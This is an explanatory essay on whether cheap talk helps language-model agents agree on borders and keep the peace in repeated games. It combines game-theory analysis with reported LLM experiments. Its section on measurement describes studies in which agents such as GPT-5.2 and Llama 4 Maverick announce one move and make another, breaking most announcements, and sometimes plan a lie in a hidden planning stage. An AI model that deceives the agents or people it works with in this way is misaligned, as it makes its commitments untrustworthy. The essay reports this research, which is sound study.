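# Does cheap talk help language-model agents agree on borders and avoid conflict in repeated games?

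## The border problem as a game, and what cheap talk is

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, cheap talk means messages that are free to send, not binding, and impossible to verify. Economists first studied it between people and firms, and researchers now also study it between language-model agents. Each agent is a language model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, that receives a game's rules and history as text and replies with messages and moves. Two agents that share a border can propose where it should run and promise to stay behind it, but either can then break that promise.

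Political scientists and computer scientists study these games for different reasons. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) uses language models as experimental subjects to test old ideas about war and peace under controlled conditions, and does not claim that the results carry over to real states. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worry about software agents from different companies working side by side, and about what happens when one announces a move and makes another.

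### What makes talk cheap

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, gave cheap talk three properties: it is costless, non-binding and non-verifiable. Costless means that sending a message, whether a promise of peace or a threat of war, does not itself change any player's score. Non-binding means that the sender can still make any move afterwards. Non-verifiable means that neither the neighbour nor a referee can check the message when it arrives. If the message is a promise of peace in a repeated game, the neighbour usually finds out one move later whether the sender raided. The neighbour still cannot know what the sender intended when making the promise, and no outside party penalises the sender for breaking it.

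*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) contrasts ordinary talk with the costly signals that the economist Michael Spence described, in which someone reveals what they know by taking an action that requires a sacrifice. An agent that disbands half its army sends a costly signal, because an agent planning a war would want to keep the troops. The rules of the game enforce a binding agreement, so an agent either cannot break it or loses points for doing so.

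Farrell and Rabin argue that cheap talk can matter even though it has no direct effect on payoffs, because listeners respond to it and their responses do affect payoffs. A misled listener makes a mistake, and where the two sides' interests overlap enough, the mistake hurts the speaker too. They also reject the belief that players who can talk will reliably find an outcome that is good for both. How much talk achieves depends on the game, and a border involves two rather different games.

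### Two problems at one border

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states begins with a bargaining problem, because a treaty can be written in many ways and the parties rank them differently. An enforcement problem usually follows, because each party may later gain by cheating. Borders fit this description well. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, describe choosing a new border as a short-term bargaining problem and a long-term coordination problem. They found that states in the twentieth century tended to solve both by reusing old administrative frontiers, and that these borders had fewer disputes afterwards.

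In this example, two agents, North and South, must each name either the river or the ridge as the border between them. North's payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

| | South chooses the river | South chooses the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| **North chooses the river** | 6, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **North chooses the ridge** | 1, 1 | 4, 6 |

The river gives North the larger share, and the ridge gives it to South. If the agents name different lines, their claims clash and each gets 1, even if each named the line its neighbour prefers. This is a normal-form game with complete information. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that "normal-form" means that everybody moves simultaneously, and "complete information" means that everybody knows the rules, the possible actions and all the payoffs.

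To work out what the agents might do, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes this as a pair of best responses, meaning that each side's strategy is its best reply to the other's. The river-or-ridge table has two equilibria in which the agents agree on a line. If both choose the river, South gets 4 and would get 1 by switching to the ridge, while North would fall from 6 to 1. The ridge is stable for the same reasons with the roles reversed, so once both agents expect the same line, nobody has to enforce it.

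This is a coordination problem because the hard part is for both sides to arrive at the same expectation. It also involves some conflict, since North prefers the river and South prefers the ridge. Game theorists call this mixture the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Farrell showed that in games with such payoffs, cheap talk achieves some coordination, but never complete coordination while any conflict of interest remains.

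The landmarks have some basis in fact. Goemans and Schultz (2017), in *The Politics of Territorial Claims*, mapped disputed and undisputed stretches of border in Africa after independence, and found disputes significantly less likely along rivers and watersheds. A watershed usually follows a ridge, so both options in the table are the kind of border that real states seem to accept easily. However, ethnic politics did more than these features to explain where states made claims.

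Fearon himself points out that a table with two choices leaves out much of bargaining. In real negotiations, the parties exchange offers and counteroffers, and one may hold out for more or bluff about the least it would accept. Farrell and Rabin make a similar point about the battle of the sexes, where the table lists the moves that earn payoffs but most of what a couple does is talk beforehand. Language-model agents have to do any such haggling in their messages.

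Now suppose the line is settled and gives each side an equal share. In each round, each agent either respects the line or raids across it.

| | South respects | South raids |
|---|---|---|
| **North respects** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **North raids** | 8, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever South does, North scores more by raiding: 8 instead of 5 if South respects the border, and 1 instead of 0 if South raids. South faces the same payoffs. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual raiding, which gives each agent 1, although both would get 5 if they respected the border. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which raiding is called defecting.

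Trusting South does not give North a reason to respect the border. If North believes that South will respect it with probability p, raiding brings in 8p + (1 − p) on average and respecting brings in 5p. Raiding is ahead by 2p + 1, which is positive for every p and grows as North trusts South more. A promise does not change these payoffs, but a binding agreement could. With a fine of 4 for each raid, raiding would bring 4 against a peaceful neighbour and −3 against a raiding one, compared with 5 and 0 for respecting the border, so respecting would be the better move in both cases.

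The game is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of its payoffs, whatever their exact size. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) write this order as T > R > P > S in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. In border terms, T is the payoff for raiding a peaceful neighbour, R for mutual respect, P for mutual raiding, and S for holding back while the neighbour raids. If raiding a peaceful neighbour has a lower payoff than mutual respect, the order becomes R > T > P > S and the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone.

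Replacing each 8 in the table with a 4 turns the game into a stag hunt. Mutual respect is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual raiding, since an agent that expects a raid gets 1 by raiding and 0 by respecting the border. The better choice now depends on p, the probability the agent assigns to the other respecting the border. Respecting it yields 5p on average and raiding yields 3p + 1, so respecting it is better when p exceeds one half. With other payoffs, the threshold can be much higher. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two stag hunters get 9 each, two rabbit hunters get 7 each, and in a mismatched pair the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag is then better only when the other player is more than seven eighths likely to do the same.

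So a message that makes North more confident that South will cooperate can change North's best move in a stag hunt, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, complained that scholars too often treated the prisoner's dilemma as the only model of cooperation, and the warning applies to experiments on language models too. Some of these experiments do use more than one game. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), for example, reports on models playing both the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, once and repeatedly, with the number of rounds known or unknown.

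### Repeated play and the horizon

Neighbours rarely meet only once. In a repeated game, agents play the same single round, called the stage game, many times, and each can base its move on what happened before. For example, an agent might respect the border until its neighbour raids, then raid in return. A surprise raid still adds 3 points, but it can end the peace in later rounds. If agents value those rounds enough, peace can be an equilibrium of the repeated game even though it is not an equilibrium of any single round. According to *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a conquest game, repeated cheap talk also lets agents revise their beliefs about who is reliable, and among several players it can help coalitions settle on one equilibrium out of many.

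The horizon is how many rounds the game lasts and whether the players know that number. If they know which round is last, both agents raid in it because there is no later peace to protect. Since raiding in the last round is certain, keeping the peace in the round before protects nothing, so they raid then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

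Chupilkin tested this game on four models. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, with outcomes ranked in the same order as in the raid table, and any attack ends the game. Every game could run for up to ten periods, but what the agents knew about the length affected how often they fought. When they knew only that the length was unknown, and could not communicate, 65% of 80 games ended in war. When they knew there would be exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. Because an attack ends the game, agents cannot retaliate or forgive, and an attacker gives up only the remaining periods. The prompts also ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values, so the models had to guess how much those periods were worth.

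Fearon argued that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce but also gives each side a reason to bargain harder, since whoever wins the better terms will enjoy them for longer. In the border game, more rounds could therefore mean fewer raids but a longer dispute over whether the border should follow the river or the ridge.

### How a language model plays one round

In these experiments, researchers present the game to the model in a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The model knows only what they include there about earlier rounds. In a simple version used by Lorè and colleagues, a standing instruction describes the setting, the two actions and the payoff table, but omits the game's usual name. The game lasts ten rounds, but the agents do not know this. In each round, the prompt adds the earlier moves and payoffs and asks for a one-sentence message. The program holds back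 the first agent's message until the second has written its own, then shows each agent the other's message and asks for a move. This order, with messages before actions, is the basic protocol of the field.

*When Agents Lie* adds a private planning stage at the start, in which each of five agents writes down the action it intends, what it will say in public, and how it will react to the others. The prompt includes a promise that no other player will see this plan. The agents then announce their intentions in turn, each after reading the earlier announcements, and finally choose their moves. After the round, every agent gives each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, and these scores go into its next planning prompt.

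By comparing the three texts, Shi and colleagues can distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind after the announcements. They caution that the model wrote the plan on request, so the plan may not reflect the computation behind the move. Asking an agent separately what it will do and what it will say may also suggest to it that the two could differ.

Departures from the basic protocol can change what a result means. In Chupilkin's game, the model returns its action, message and reasoning in a single reply, and the neighbour cannot read the message until the next period, so a promise made in the first period cannot influence the first move. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements and then asked one model at a time for its move. Every model therefore had the same incentives to depart from its announcement, which allows a clean comparison of how willing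 the models were to do so but provides little evidence about which promises they would choose to make.

### What researchers can measure

The simplest outcome to measure is whether either agent attacked. Chupilkin also records when the war began and whether one or both sides attacked. In the river-or-ridge game, the natural measure is how often the two agents name the same line. Researchers can add up payoffs in either game. When agents announce their moves, researchers can also calculate the commitment-breaking rate, which is the share of cases in which an agent's action differs from the one it announced.

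These measures can give different results. A one-sided raid gives 8 and 0 and a mutual raid gives 1 and 1, but each adds one to a count of rounds with an attack. If two agents settle on the river every time, they agree perfectly, but South gets two thirds of what North gets.

Broken promises are an even less reliable guide to harm. *When Agents Lie* includes the diner's dilemma, a game in which five agents split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish, though all would do better if everyone ordered the cheap one. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, broke 98% of their announcements but earned 2.99 each on average, close to the 3.00 for full cooperation, because they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke 97% and earned 2.00, the payoff for full defection. In a border game, the Llama agents' behavior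 would correspond to threatening a raid and not carrying it out.

Agents can also become honest without cooperating. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 play together, both at first mostly announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. Within a few rounds they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and trust scores rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, but payoffs stayed at 2.00 throughout.

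Lorè and colleagues instead measure how often an agent switches its move from one round to the next. An overall respect rate of 50% could come from agents that never change their move or from agents that all alternate, and only the switching rate distinguishes the two cases. The switching rate doesn't depend on which move an agent repeats, so two neighbours that raid each other every round count as perfectly stable.

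## How a message can settle where the border runs

In the river-or-ridge game, either line works once both agents expect it, but the payoffs don't determine which one to expect. A message such as "I choose the river" can create that expectation if the neighbour believes it and has not just announced the ridge. Farrell worked out how much such messages help firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He noted that the analysis applies equally to bargaining in which everybody knows the payoffs, and a dispute over two known lines fits that description.

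### Choosing a line in silence

Suppose first that North and South must choose a line at the same moment and cannot talk. To agree, one agent has to give way, and neither has a reason to be the one. Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that Farrell captured this difficulty by assuming that both players use the same strategy. The only equilibrium that meets this assumption is mixed, with each agent picking its favourite line with some probability q and the other line otherwise.

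An agent will randomise only if both choices give it the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would always take the better one. If South picks the ridge with probability q, North can expect:

- from choosing the river, 6(1 − q) + 1q = 6 − 5q
- from choosing the ridge, 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

These are equal when q = 5/8. The agents end up on the same line when exactly one of them gives way, which happens with probability 2 × 5/8 × 3/8, or about 47%. Each agent's expected payoff is 6 − 5 × 5/8 = 2.875, less than the 4 it would get if both settled on its neighbour's favourite line.

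### Adding a round of announcements

Suppose both agents announce a line at the same time, before they choose. In Farrell's model, players take a pair of announcements literally if it describes an equilibrium and ignore it otherwise. If both announce the river, both then choose the river, and neither would gain by choosing differently. If one announces the river and the other the ridge, they play the same mixed strategy as they would without announcements, with an expected payoff of 2.875.

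Let r be the probability that each agent announces its favourite. North can expect:

- from announcing the river, 6(1 − r) + 2.875r
- from announcing the ridge, 4r + 2.875(1 − r)

These are equal when 4.25r = 3.125, so r is about 0.735. The announcements then match with probability 2 × 0.735 × 0.265, or about 39%. In the other 61% of cases, the agents still choose the same line 47% of the time by chance, which adds 29 percentage points. Agreement therefore rises from 47% to about 68%, and each agent's expected payoff rises from 2.875 to about 3.70.

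Agents insist on their favourite more often when announcing (74%) than they did when choosing in silence (63%), because they lose less from a failed announcement than from a failed choice. This matters more when there are several rounds of talk, which Farrell's model allows. Talk ends as soon as the two announcements match. The same calculation works for each extra round if 2.875 is replaced by the value of the game with one round fewer.

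| Rounds of talk | Chance that an agent first announces its favourite | Chance of ending on the same line | Expected payoff for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47% | 2.88 |
| One | 74% | 68% | 3.70 |
| Two | 89% | 74% | 3.97 |
| Three | 98% | 75% | 4.00 |

Extra rounds of talk soon add little. An agent with more rounds ahead of it risks less by holding out at first, so most of the extra talk is spent holding out. However many rounds there are, the agents still clash a quarter of the time, and the expected payoff never passes 4, which is what an agent gets by conceding at once. This fits a result of Rabin's, described by Farrell and Rabin, that with enough rounds of talk, each player in any plausible equilibrium expects at least what it would get in the other player's favourite equilibrium.

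Talk can raise agreement more when the two lines are closer in value to each agent. If each agent got 5.1 from its favourite line and 4.9 from the other, unlimited talk would raise agreement from 50% to nearly 98%. If each got 8 and 2, agreement would rise only from 22% to 25%. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that Farrell's model relies on the assumption that a firm that stays out is better off when its rival enters than when both stay out. Similarly, the side that gives way at a border must still prefer a settled line to a clash. If the less favoured line were worth only 1 to each agent, the same as a clash, neither would have any reason to concede and talk would add nothing.

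### Messages that nobody heeds

All of this assumes that the agents listen to each other, but there is also an equilibrium in which they don't. If South ignores North's messages, North may as well send noise, which South is then right to ignore. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. In the river-or-ridge game, it leaves the agents with 47% agreement and 2.875 each, the same as if they could not talk.

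Farrell and Rabin show that an equilibrium in which players ignore messages always exists, but they think it a silly prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. In their view, people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Crawford explains that the standard methods for discarding implausible equilibria work from payoffs, which cheap-talk messages do not directly affect. Those methods therefore cannot settle whether players will heed each other, and experiments are needed to find out.

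Messages mostly help human players coordinate. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had people play a single round with no messages, with messages from one player only, or with messages from both. Communication significantly increased how often the players reached an equilibrium, and it worked best when only one of them could send messages.

The border game suggests why. If only North can speak, it announces the river, South's best reply is the river, and they agree every time. South gets 4, more than the 3.70 it could expect from one round of two-way talk. Farrell and Rabin caution that many players in the experiment, which used a somewhat different game, announced moves they would not have wanted to carry out, apparently hoping for a better payoff than any equilibrium offered. These announcements may have made two-way talk look worse than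 it would in the border game.

### One word in a stag hunt

Language models learn from human text, so they might start from the usual meanings of words too. Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested messages of a single word. Four agents, each a different model (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3), chose whether to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. If anyone hunted hare, the hare hunters got 3 and the stag hunters got nothing.

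Hunting stag is the better choice when an agent thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will hunt stag too. If it treats their choices as independent and equally likely to be stag, it has to be about 67% sure that each one will hunt stag. In the version with talk, every agent broadcast one word of its choice before the hunt.

The published paper reports that cooperation rose from 0% without the word to 48.3% with it, but the second figure is probably half of what it should be. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran groups of two pairs of related models, and their results table gives these groups 50.0% cooperation with talk. Yet they report that the same groups averaged 30 points with no variation. That is the maximum for three rounds and is possible only if every model hunted stag in every round. Their appendix gives 100% for these groups.

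A likely explanation is that the calculation counted messages as well as moves, so half the entries could never register as hunting stag. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, cites the original result as 96.7%, double the published figure.

The rise from zero is large on either figure, though the prompts may account for some of it. The agents that could talk were instructed to send a message that would help them coordinate, while the silent agents got no equivalent instruction. The wording of the messages mattered too. "Stag" made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. "Together" and "cooperate" worked less well, which Madmoun and Lahlou attribute to the fact that neither word names a move. At a border, naming a move would mean proposing the river as the line, rather than promising to be reasonable.

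El Mir and colleagues ran the same game with the same four models in 20 trials of five rounds each. With honest agents, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds. The share of individual agents hunting stag fell from 98% in the first round to 85% in the last. When each agent could see the words of only two of the other three agents, and the prompt told it so, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the limit was the same but the prompt mentioned neither the limit nor the number of players, the figure was 100%. The researchers conjecture that being told about the limit made agents worry about the player they could not hear.

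Madmoun and Lahlou also tested talk with three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, in a game where four agents contribute tokens to a shared pot. Cooperation rose from 0% to 100% when the agents could talk. However, the game multiplied the pot by four and split it four ways, so each agent got back every token it contributed and lost nothing by cooperating. Everybody wanted the same outcome, as in the stag hunt.

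### When each agent prefers a different outcome

The closest test of the border problem on language models was less encouraging. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, two agents running on the same model played the battle of the sexes. If they chose the same option, the agent who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7; otherwise, neither got any. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and the prompts were in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. The researchers gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality without telling the other agent. In the games with talk, each agent sent its partner one message before every move.

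With these payoffs, Farrell's model predicts 48% agreement without talk and 71% after one round of announcements. The agents did not follow this pattern. In ten-round games without talk, GPT-4o agents almost always mismatched at first but improved to moderate agreement. With talk, they improved only slightly and agreed less often overall. Llama agents improved a little over the game without talk and got slightly worse over the game with talk.

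The results also varied with the language, as the agents' total rewards show:

| Model and language | Effect of talk in the battle of the sexes | Effect of talk in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, English | Often slightly worse | Mostly better |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Arabic | Often slightly worse | Better |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Vietnamese | Equal or better | Worse |
| GPT-4o, all three languages | Varied | Generally slightly worse |

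For Llama, talk helped in one game in roughly the same languages where it hurt in the other. This pattern is hard to interpret because each configuration of the battle of the sexes ran only ten times and the confidence intervals are wide, so the differences between languages may be partly noise. It is safer to conclude that talk did not produce the clear improvement Farrell's model predicts. Llama's messages averaged more than 660 characters in the repeated English games, so short messages were not the obstacle.

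The near-total mismatch at the start of GPT-4o's silent games is odd, because two agents choosing by coin toss would match half the time. Perhaps two copies of a model, placed in mirror-image positions, tend to reason alike, so they clash whether both insist on their favourite or both give way. In a stag hunt, the same likeness helps. Madmoun and Lahlou's groups of related models reached 52.2% cooperation without any talk, against 0% for groups of four different models. If this is right, agents built on the same model need a message more at a border than in a stag hunt, and the message has to make them act differently from each other.

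### Words, numbers and silence

The same six researchers (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) later compared pairs of GPT-4o agents that communicated in English, communicated only by sending ten numbers with no agreed meaning, or stayed silent, in *When Numbers Start Talking*. As controls, some agents produced numbers with no instruction to communicate, and others received random numbers from a computer program. The agents again had cooperative or selfish personalities. Each pairing played a single-round game 50 times and a ten-round game 20 times, and all agents knew how long the game would last.

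In the stag hunt, the effect of English messages depended on the length of the game. When a cooperative agent met a selfish one for a single round, cooperation was visibly lower with English messages than without messages. In the last round of the ten-round games, the same pairing cooperated more with English than under any other condition. Pairs of cooperative agents cooperated fully in the last round under every condition, so messages could not increase their cooperation.

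The number messages remove the shared language that Farrell's model relies on, but they were not just noise. In the single-round stag hunt, almost a third of the numbers the agents sent were 4, which was also the payoff for mutual cooperation, whereas the numbers they produced without any instruction to communicate were close to random.

But the numbers had much less effect on play than English did in the repeated games. Buscemi and colleagues correlated cooperation under each condition with cooperation under English. The correlation was 0.49 for ordinary decimal numbers and 0.44 for silence. A message can evidently have a pattern and still do little to coordinate the agents, which is close to babbling.

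This study also included snowdrift, a game that resembles the border problem because each player wants the other to give way. Talk made no discernible difference in single-round play. However, the payoffs printed in the paper (5, 3, 1 and 0) are in the order of a prisoner's dilemma, so the result is weak evidence about whether talk helps players choose a line.

### From the stag to the border

The one-word experiments show that language models can use a message to coordinate, at least when the same outcome is best for all of them. In the stag hunt, every agent gets its highest payoff when everybody hunts stag, so the agents have no reason to disagree about which word to send. But in the river-or-ridge game, North would say "river" and South would say "ridge", and they would be no closer to a border even if both messages were clear and sincere. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people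 on a pavement who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass.

A success rate of 97% in a stag hunt is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would agree on a border. Even Farrell's players, who trust every matching pair of announcements, succeed only 68% of the time with one round of talk. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at resolving a deadlock, but they would still need some reason for one side to give way.

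The rules of the game could let only one agent propose a line, as in the most successful version of the experiment on people. In all the language-model games above, every agent could speak and nobody's word counted for more. A convention could also settle the border. Farrell and Rabin generally prefer talk to convention, since a conventional choice may not suit anyone very well, but they make an exception when it is unclear who controls the conversation. If both agents follow a rule such as "take the river if there is one", North gets 6 and South gets 4 without exchanging messages. The old administrative frontiers that Carter and Goemans found states reusing may have worked in a similar way.

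Neither solution is fair to the side that gives way. Farrell and Rabin describe a fairer one that uses messages as a coin toss. Each agent announces "odd" or "even" at random. If the words match, both choose the river, and if they differ, both choose the ridge. As long as one agent picks each word with equal probability, the other cannot change the odds, and after the announcements neither gains by choosing a different line. The agents would agree every time and expect 5 points each, compared with 4 from unlimited argument. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would settle on this method, because they expect players to argue for their preferred line instead.

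## When a promise to respect the border can be believed

Once North and South have settled on the river as their border, neither gains by naming another line, but either may gain by sending raiders across the river. Suppose North says "I will respect the border". Farrell and Rabin offer two tests of whether South should believe this. A message is self-committing if the sender will want to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

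In the river-or-ridge game, "I choose the river" passes both tests, so it is easier to believe than a promise not to raid. If South believes the message and chooses the river, North does best to choose the river too. If North meant to choose the ridge, it would want South to expect the ridge, because misleading South would give North a payoff of 1 instead of 4.

### A promise in a single round

In the respect-or-raid table, North's promise to respect the border fails both tests. It is not self-committing, because if South believes it and respects the border, North gets 8 by raiding and only 5 by keeping its word. It is not self-signalling either, because North wants South to respect the border whether or not North plans to raid. If South does so rather than raiding, North gets 8 instead of 1 when it raids and 5 instead of 0 when it doesn't.

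Farrell and Rabin conclude that talk cannot get the players to cooperate here, but add that people playing for moderate stakes often act as if they preferred to cooperate with a cooperator. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found little sign of this among students in Barcelona. Two cooperators earned 90 each and two defectors 70 each. When only one player defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator 10. One player in each pair sent a written message first. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 games and kept the promise in 7 of those 71. Their partners cooperated in only 6 of the 71, so they evidently expected the promises to be broken.

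### When raiding pays less

In the stag-hunt version of the table, raiding a peaceful neighbour yields 4 instead of 8. If South believes North's promise and respects the border, North gets 5 by respecting it too and 4 by raiding, so the promise is now self-committing.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that this is not enough. A North that has decided to raid still wants South to hold back, because North then gets 4 instead of 1. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest North, and South would learn nothing from it.

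Whether a promise of peace changes South's move depends on how many would-be raiders lie. South respects the border only if it is more than 50% sure that North will too. If South starts at 40% and every North promises peace, South stays at 40% and raids. But if all the honest Norths promise and only half of the raiders do, then out of every hundred Norths, 40 honest ones and 30 raiders make the promise. Hearing it raises South's estimate to 57%, so South respects the border. With these numbers, the promise changes South's move as long as fewer than two thirds of raiders lie.

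Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would do a good deal to help players reach the better outcome. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, also finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem.

### Testing Aumann's objection on people

Charness also gave students a stag hunt of the kind Aumann had in mind. If both players took the risky option, they earned 90 each, and if both played safe, they earned 70 each. In a mismatched pair, the safe player earned 80 and the risk-taker earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. Both players took the risky option in 16% of games without messages and in 86% of games where one player first sent a note announcing a move. The 86% figure hardly varied between versions, although for the risk to be worth taking, the receiver needed to be 67% sure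 that the sender would also take it in the mildest version and 88% sure in the harshest.

In another treatment, the sender had to choose a move before writing the note. Senders still announced the risky option in 82% of games, but both players took it in only 38%. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's objection is compelling if a player picks a move and then a message, but less clear if the message comes first. A sender who has not yet chosen a move and expects the listener to trust the promise does best by keeping it. The 38% is an average across six groups that differed widely. Two took the risky option almost every time, and two soon abandoned it.

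Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got results closer to Aumann's prediction. They compared two stag hunts at the University of Manchester that differed only in the payoffs for playing safe. In one, the safe option always gave 800 points, so players who meant to choose it had no reason to lie about their choice. In the other, a safe player earned 900 points against a risk-taker and 700 against another safe player, and so could gain 200 by persuading the other player to take the risk.

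In a game where players had no reason to lie, letting both announce their moves raised the rate at which both took the risky option from 2% to 70%. In a game where they did have a reason to lie, the rate rose only from 5.5% to 18.5%, and even after both had announced the risky option, players followed through less than half the time.

Charness then used the payoffs from the second Manchester game but let only one player send a message, and both players took the risky option in 84% of games. The difference from the Manchester result could come from the one-way messages, the use of written notes instead of computer messages, or the students, and Charness could not say which. So the payoffs alone do not determine how much people trust a self-serving promise.

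Language-model agents usually send messages before they move, which is the order that favoured trust in the Barcelona experiment. The private planning stage that Shi and colleagues added is closer to the reverse order, in which players choose a move before sending a message. If models respond to the order as people do, planning first might make their promises less reliable.

### Retaliation in a repeated game

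In a repeated game, South can answer a raid later, which can make a promise worth keeping even when raiding a peaceful neighbour pays 8. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. Both agents plan to respect the border until somebody raids, and to raid in every round after that. North can expect:

- from respecting the border throughout, 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ)
- from raiding now, 8 + δ + δ² + … = 8 + δ/(1 − δ)

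Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that respecting the border is at least as good when 5 ≥ 8(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 3/7, or about 43%. At that value, the game lasts 1.75 rounds on average, so peace can hold even when the game is expected to be short. The threat is also believable, because once both agents expect raids in every round, an agent that held back alone would get 0 instead of 1.

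South could also retaliate for a fixed number of rounds and then return to peace. A surprise raid gains North 3 points, and each round of mutual raiding costs it 4 compared with peace. Shorter retaliation therefore works only if the game is more likely to continue:

| Rounds of retaliation | Lowest continuation probability that sustains peace |
|---|---|
| One | 75% |
| Two | 50% |
| Three | 45% |
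| Permanent | 43% |

These calculations involve no messages, but they assume that both agents have the same plan in mind. Raiding in every round is also an equilibrium for any δ. North and South can use messages to agree that the river is the border, that soldiers on the far bank count as a raid but a fishing boat does not, and that a raid will bring two rounds of raids in return. Without a shared definition of a raid, South might retaliate against something North thought was allowed, and North would then think South had broken the peace.

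Farrell and Rabin examine a similar proposal between two firms that could both profit by restricting their output. Each firm would limit its output until the other cheated, then return to ordinary competition. The proposal is self-committing if the firms care enough about future profits, but it is not self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to hold back. At the border, a North that intends to raid at once gets 8 points if South accepts the plan and 1 if it doesn't. Both sides raid afterwards in either case, so lying gains North 7 points.

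They note an exception for punishments that leave a cheat sufficiently worse off than if the two sides had never cooperated. In this example, the punishment would have to leave North more than 7 points worse off over the later rounds than ordinary mutual raiding would. But Farrell and Rabin do not think talk between firms is harmless just because it fails the self-signalling test. Competition law discourages rivals from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin say experiments generally support this position.

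Retaliation also requires the victim to survive. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation protects neither of them, however often they expect to meet, because the victim may be dead. If a single raid eliminated South and gave North 8 in every round from then on, raiding would be worth 8/(1 − δ) and peace 5/(1 − δ), so no value of δ would sustain peace.

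### When the agents know the last round

When agents know which round is last, they can attack in that round without fear of later retaliation. By backward induction, they then have no reason to cooperate in earlier rounds either, so a promise to respect the border is no more believable than in a single-round game. In line with this, Chupilkin's models attacked in every game when they knew its exact length.

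The same argument applies if the agents are told only that the game cannot go past round ten, and not exactly when it will end, because no round can follow the tenth. To rule this out, a researcher has to avoid giving any upper limit, and even then a model might guess one.

If raiding a peaceful neighbour has a payoff of 4, mutual respect is an equilibrium even in the last round, so the unravelling need not begin and the agents can expect peace to the end. Knowing which round is last is a problem for border promises mainly when raiding a peaceful neighbour has a higher payoff than peace.

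### Forgiving a raid

Talk after a raid can weaken the threat of retaliation that was meant to prevent raids. Suppose North has raided and South is about to retaliate permanently. Each agent would then get 1 point per round, compared with 5 if they returned to peace. North can point this out, apologise and propose a fresh start, and South gains by accepting. Game theorists call this renegotiation. But if North foresees it, North can gain 3 extra points by raiding without losing any later.

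The agents can forgive some raids and still deter them if the game is likely to last. If South forgives a raid at once with probability f and otherwise retaliates for good, raiding lowers North's total payoff in later rounds by 4δ(1 − f)/(1 − δ) on average. This loss must be at least 3 to deter the raid. South can therefore forgive at most half the time when the game continues with probability 60%, and up to eleven times out of twelve when that probability is 90%.

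South could instead demand compensation. North would hold back for one round while South raided, and then peace would resume. South would get 8 in that round instead of 5, so North could not persuade it to skip the penalty. North would gain 3 from its original raid but, unlike with an apology, lose 5 one round later, so the plan deters raids when 5δ ≥ 3, or δ is at least 60%. At that value, North would also rather accept the penalty than refuse it, since refusing would gain it 1 point but delay the return to peace by a round.

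### Bargaining when each side has secrets

So far, both agents have known all the payoffs. But when they bargain over where the border should run, each may know something the other doesn't, such as how strong its army is or how much a war would hurt it.

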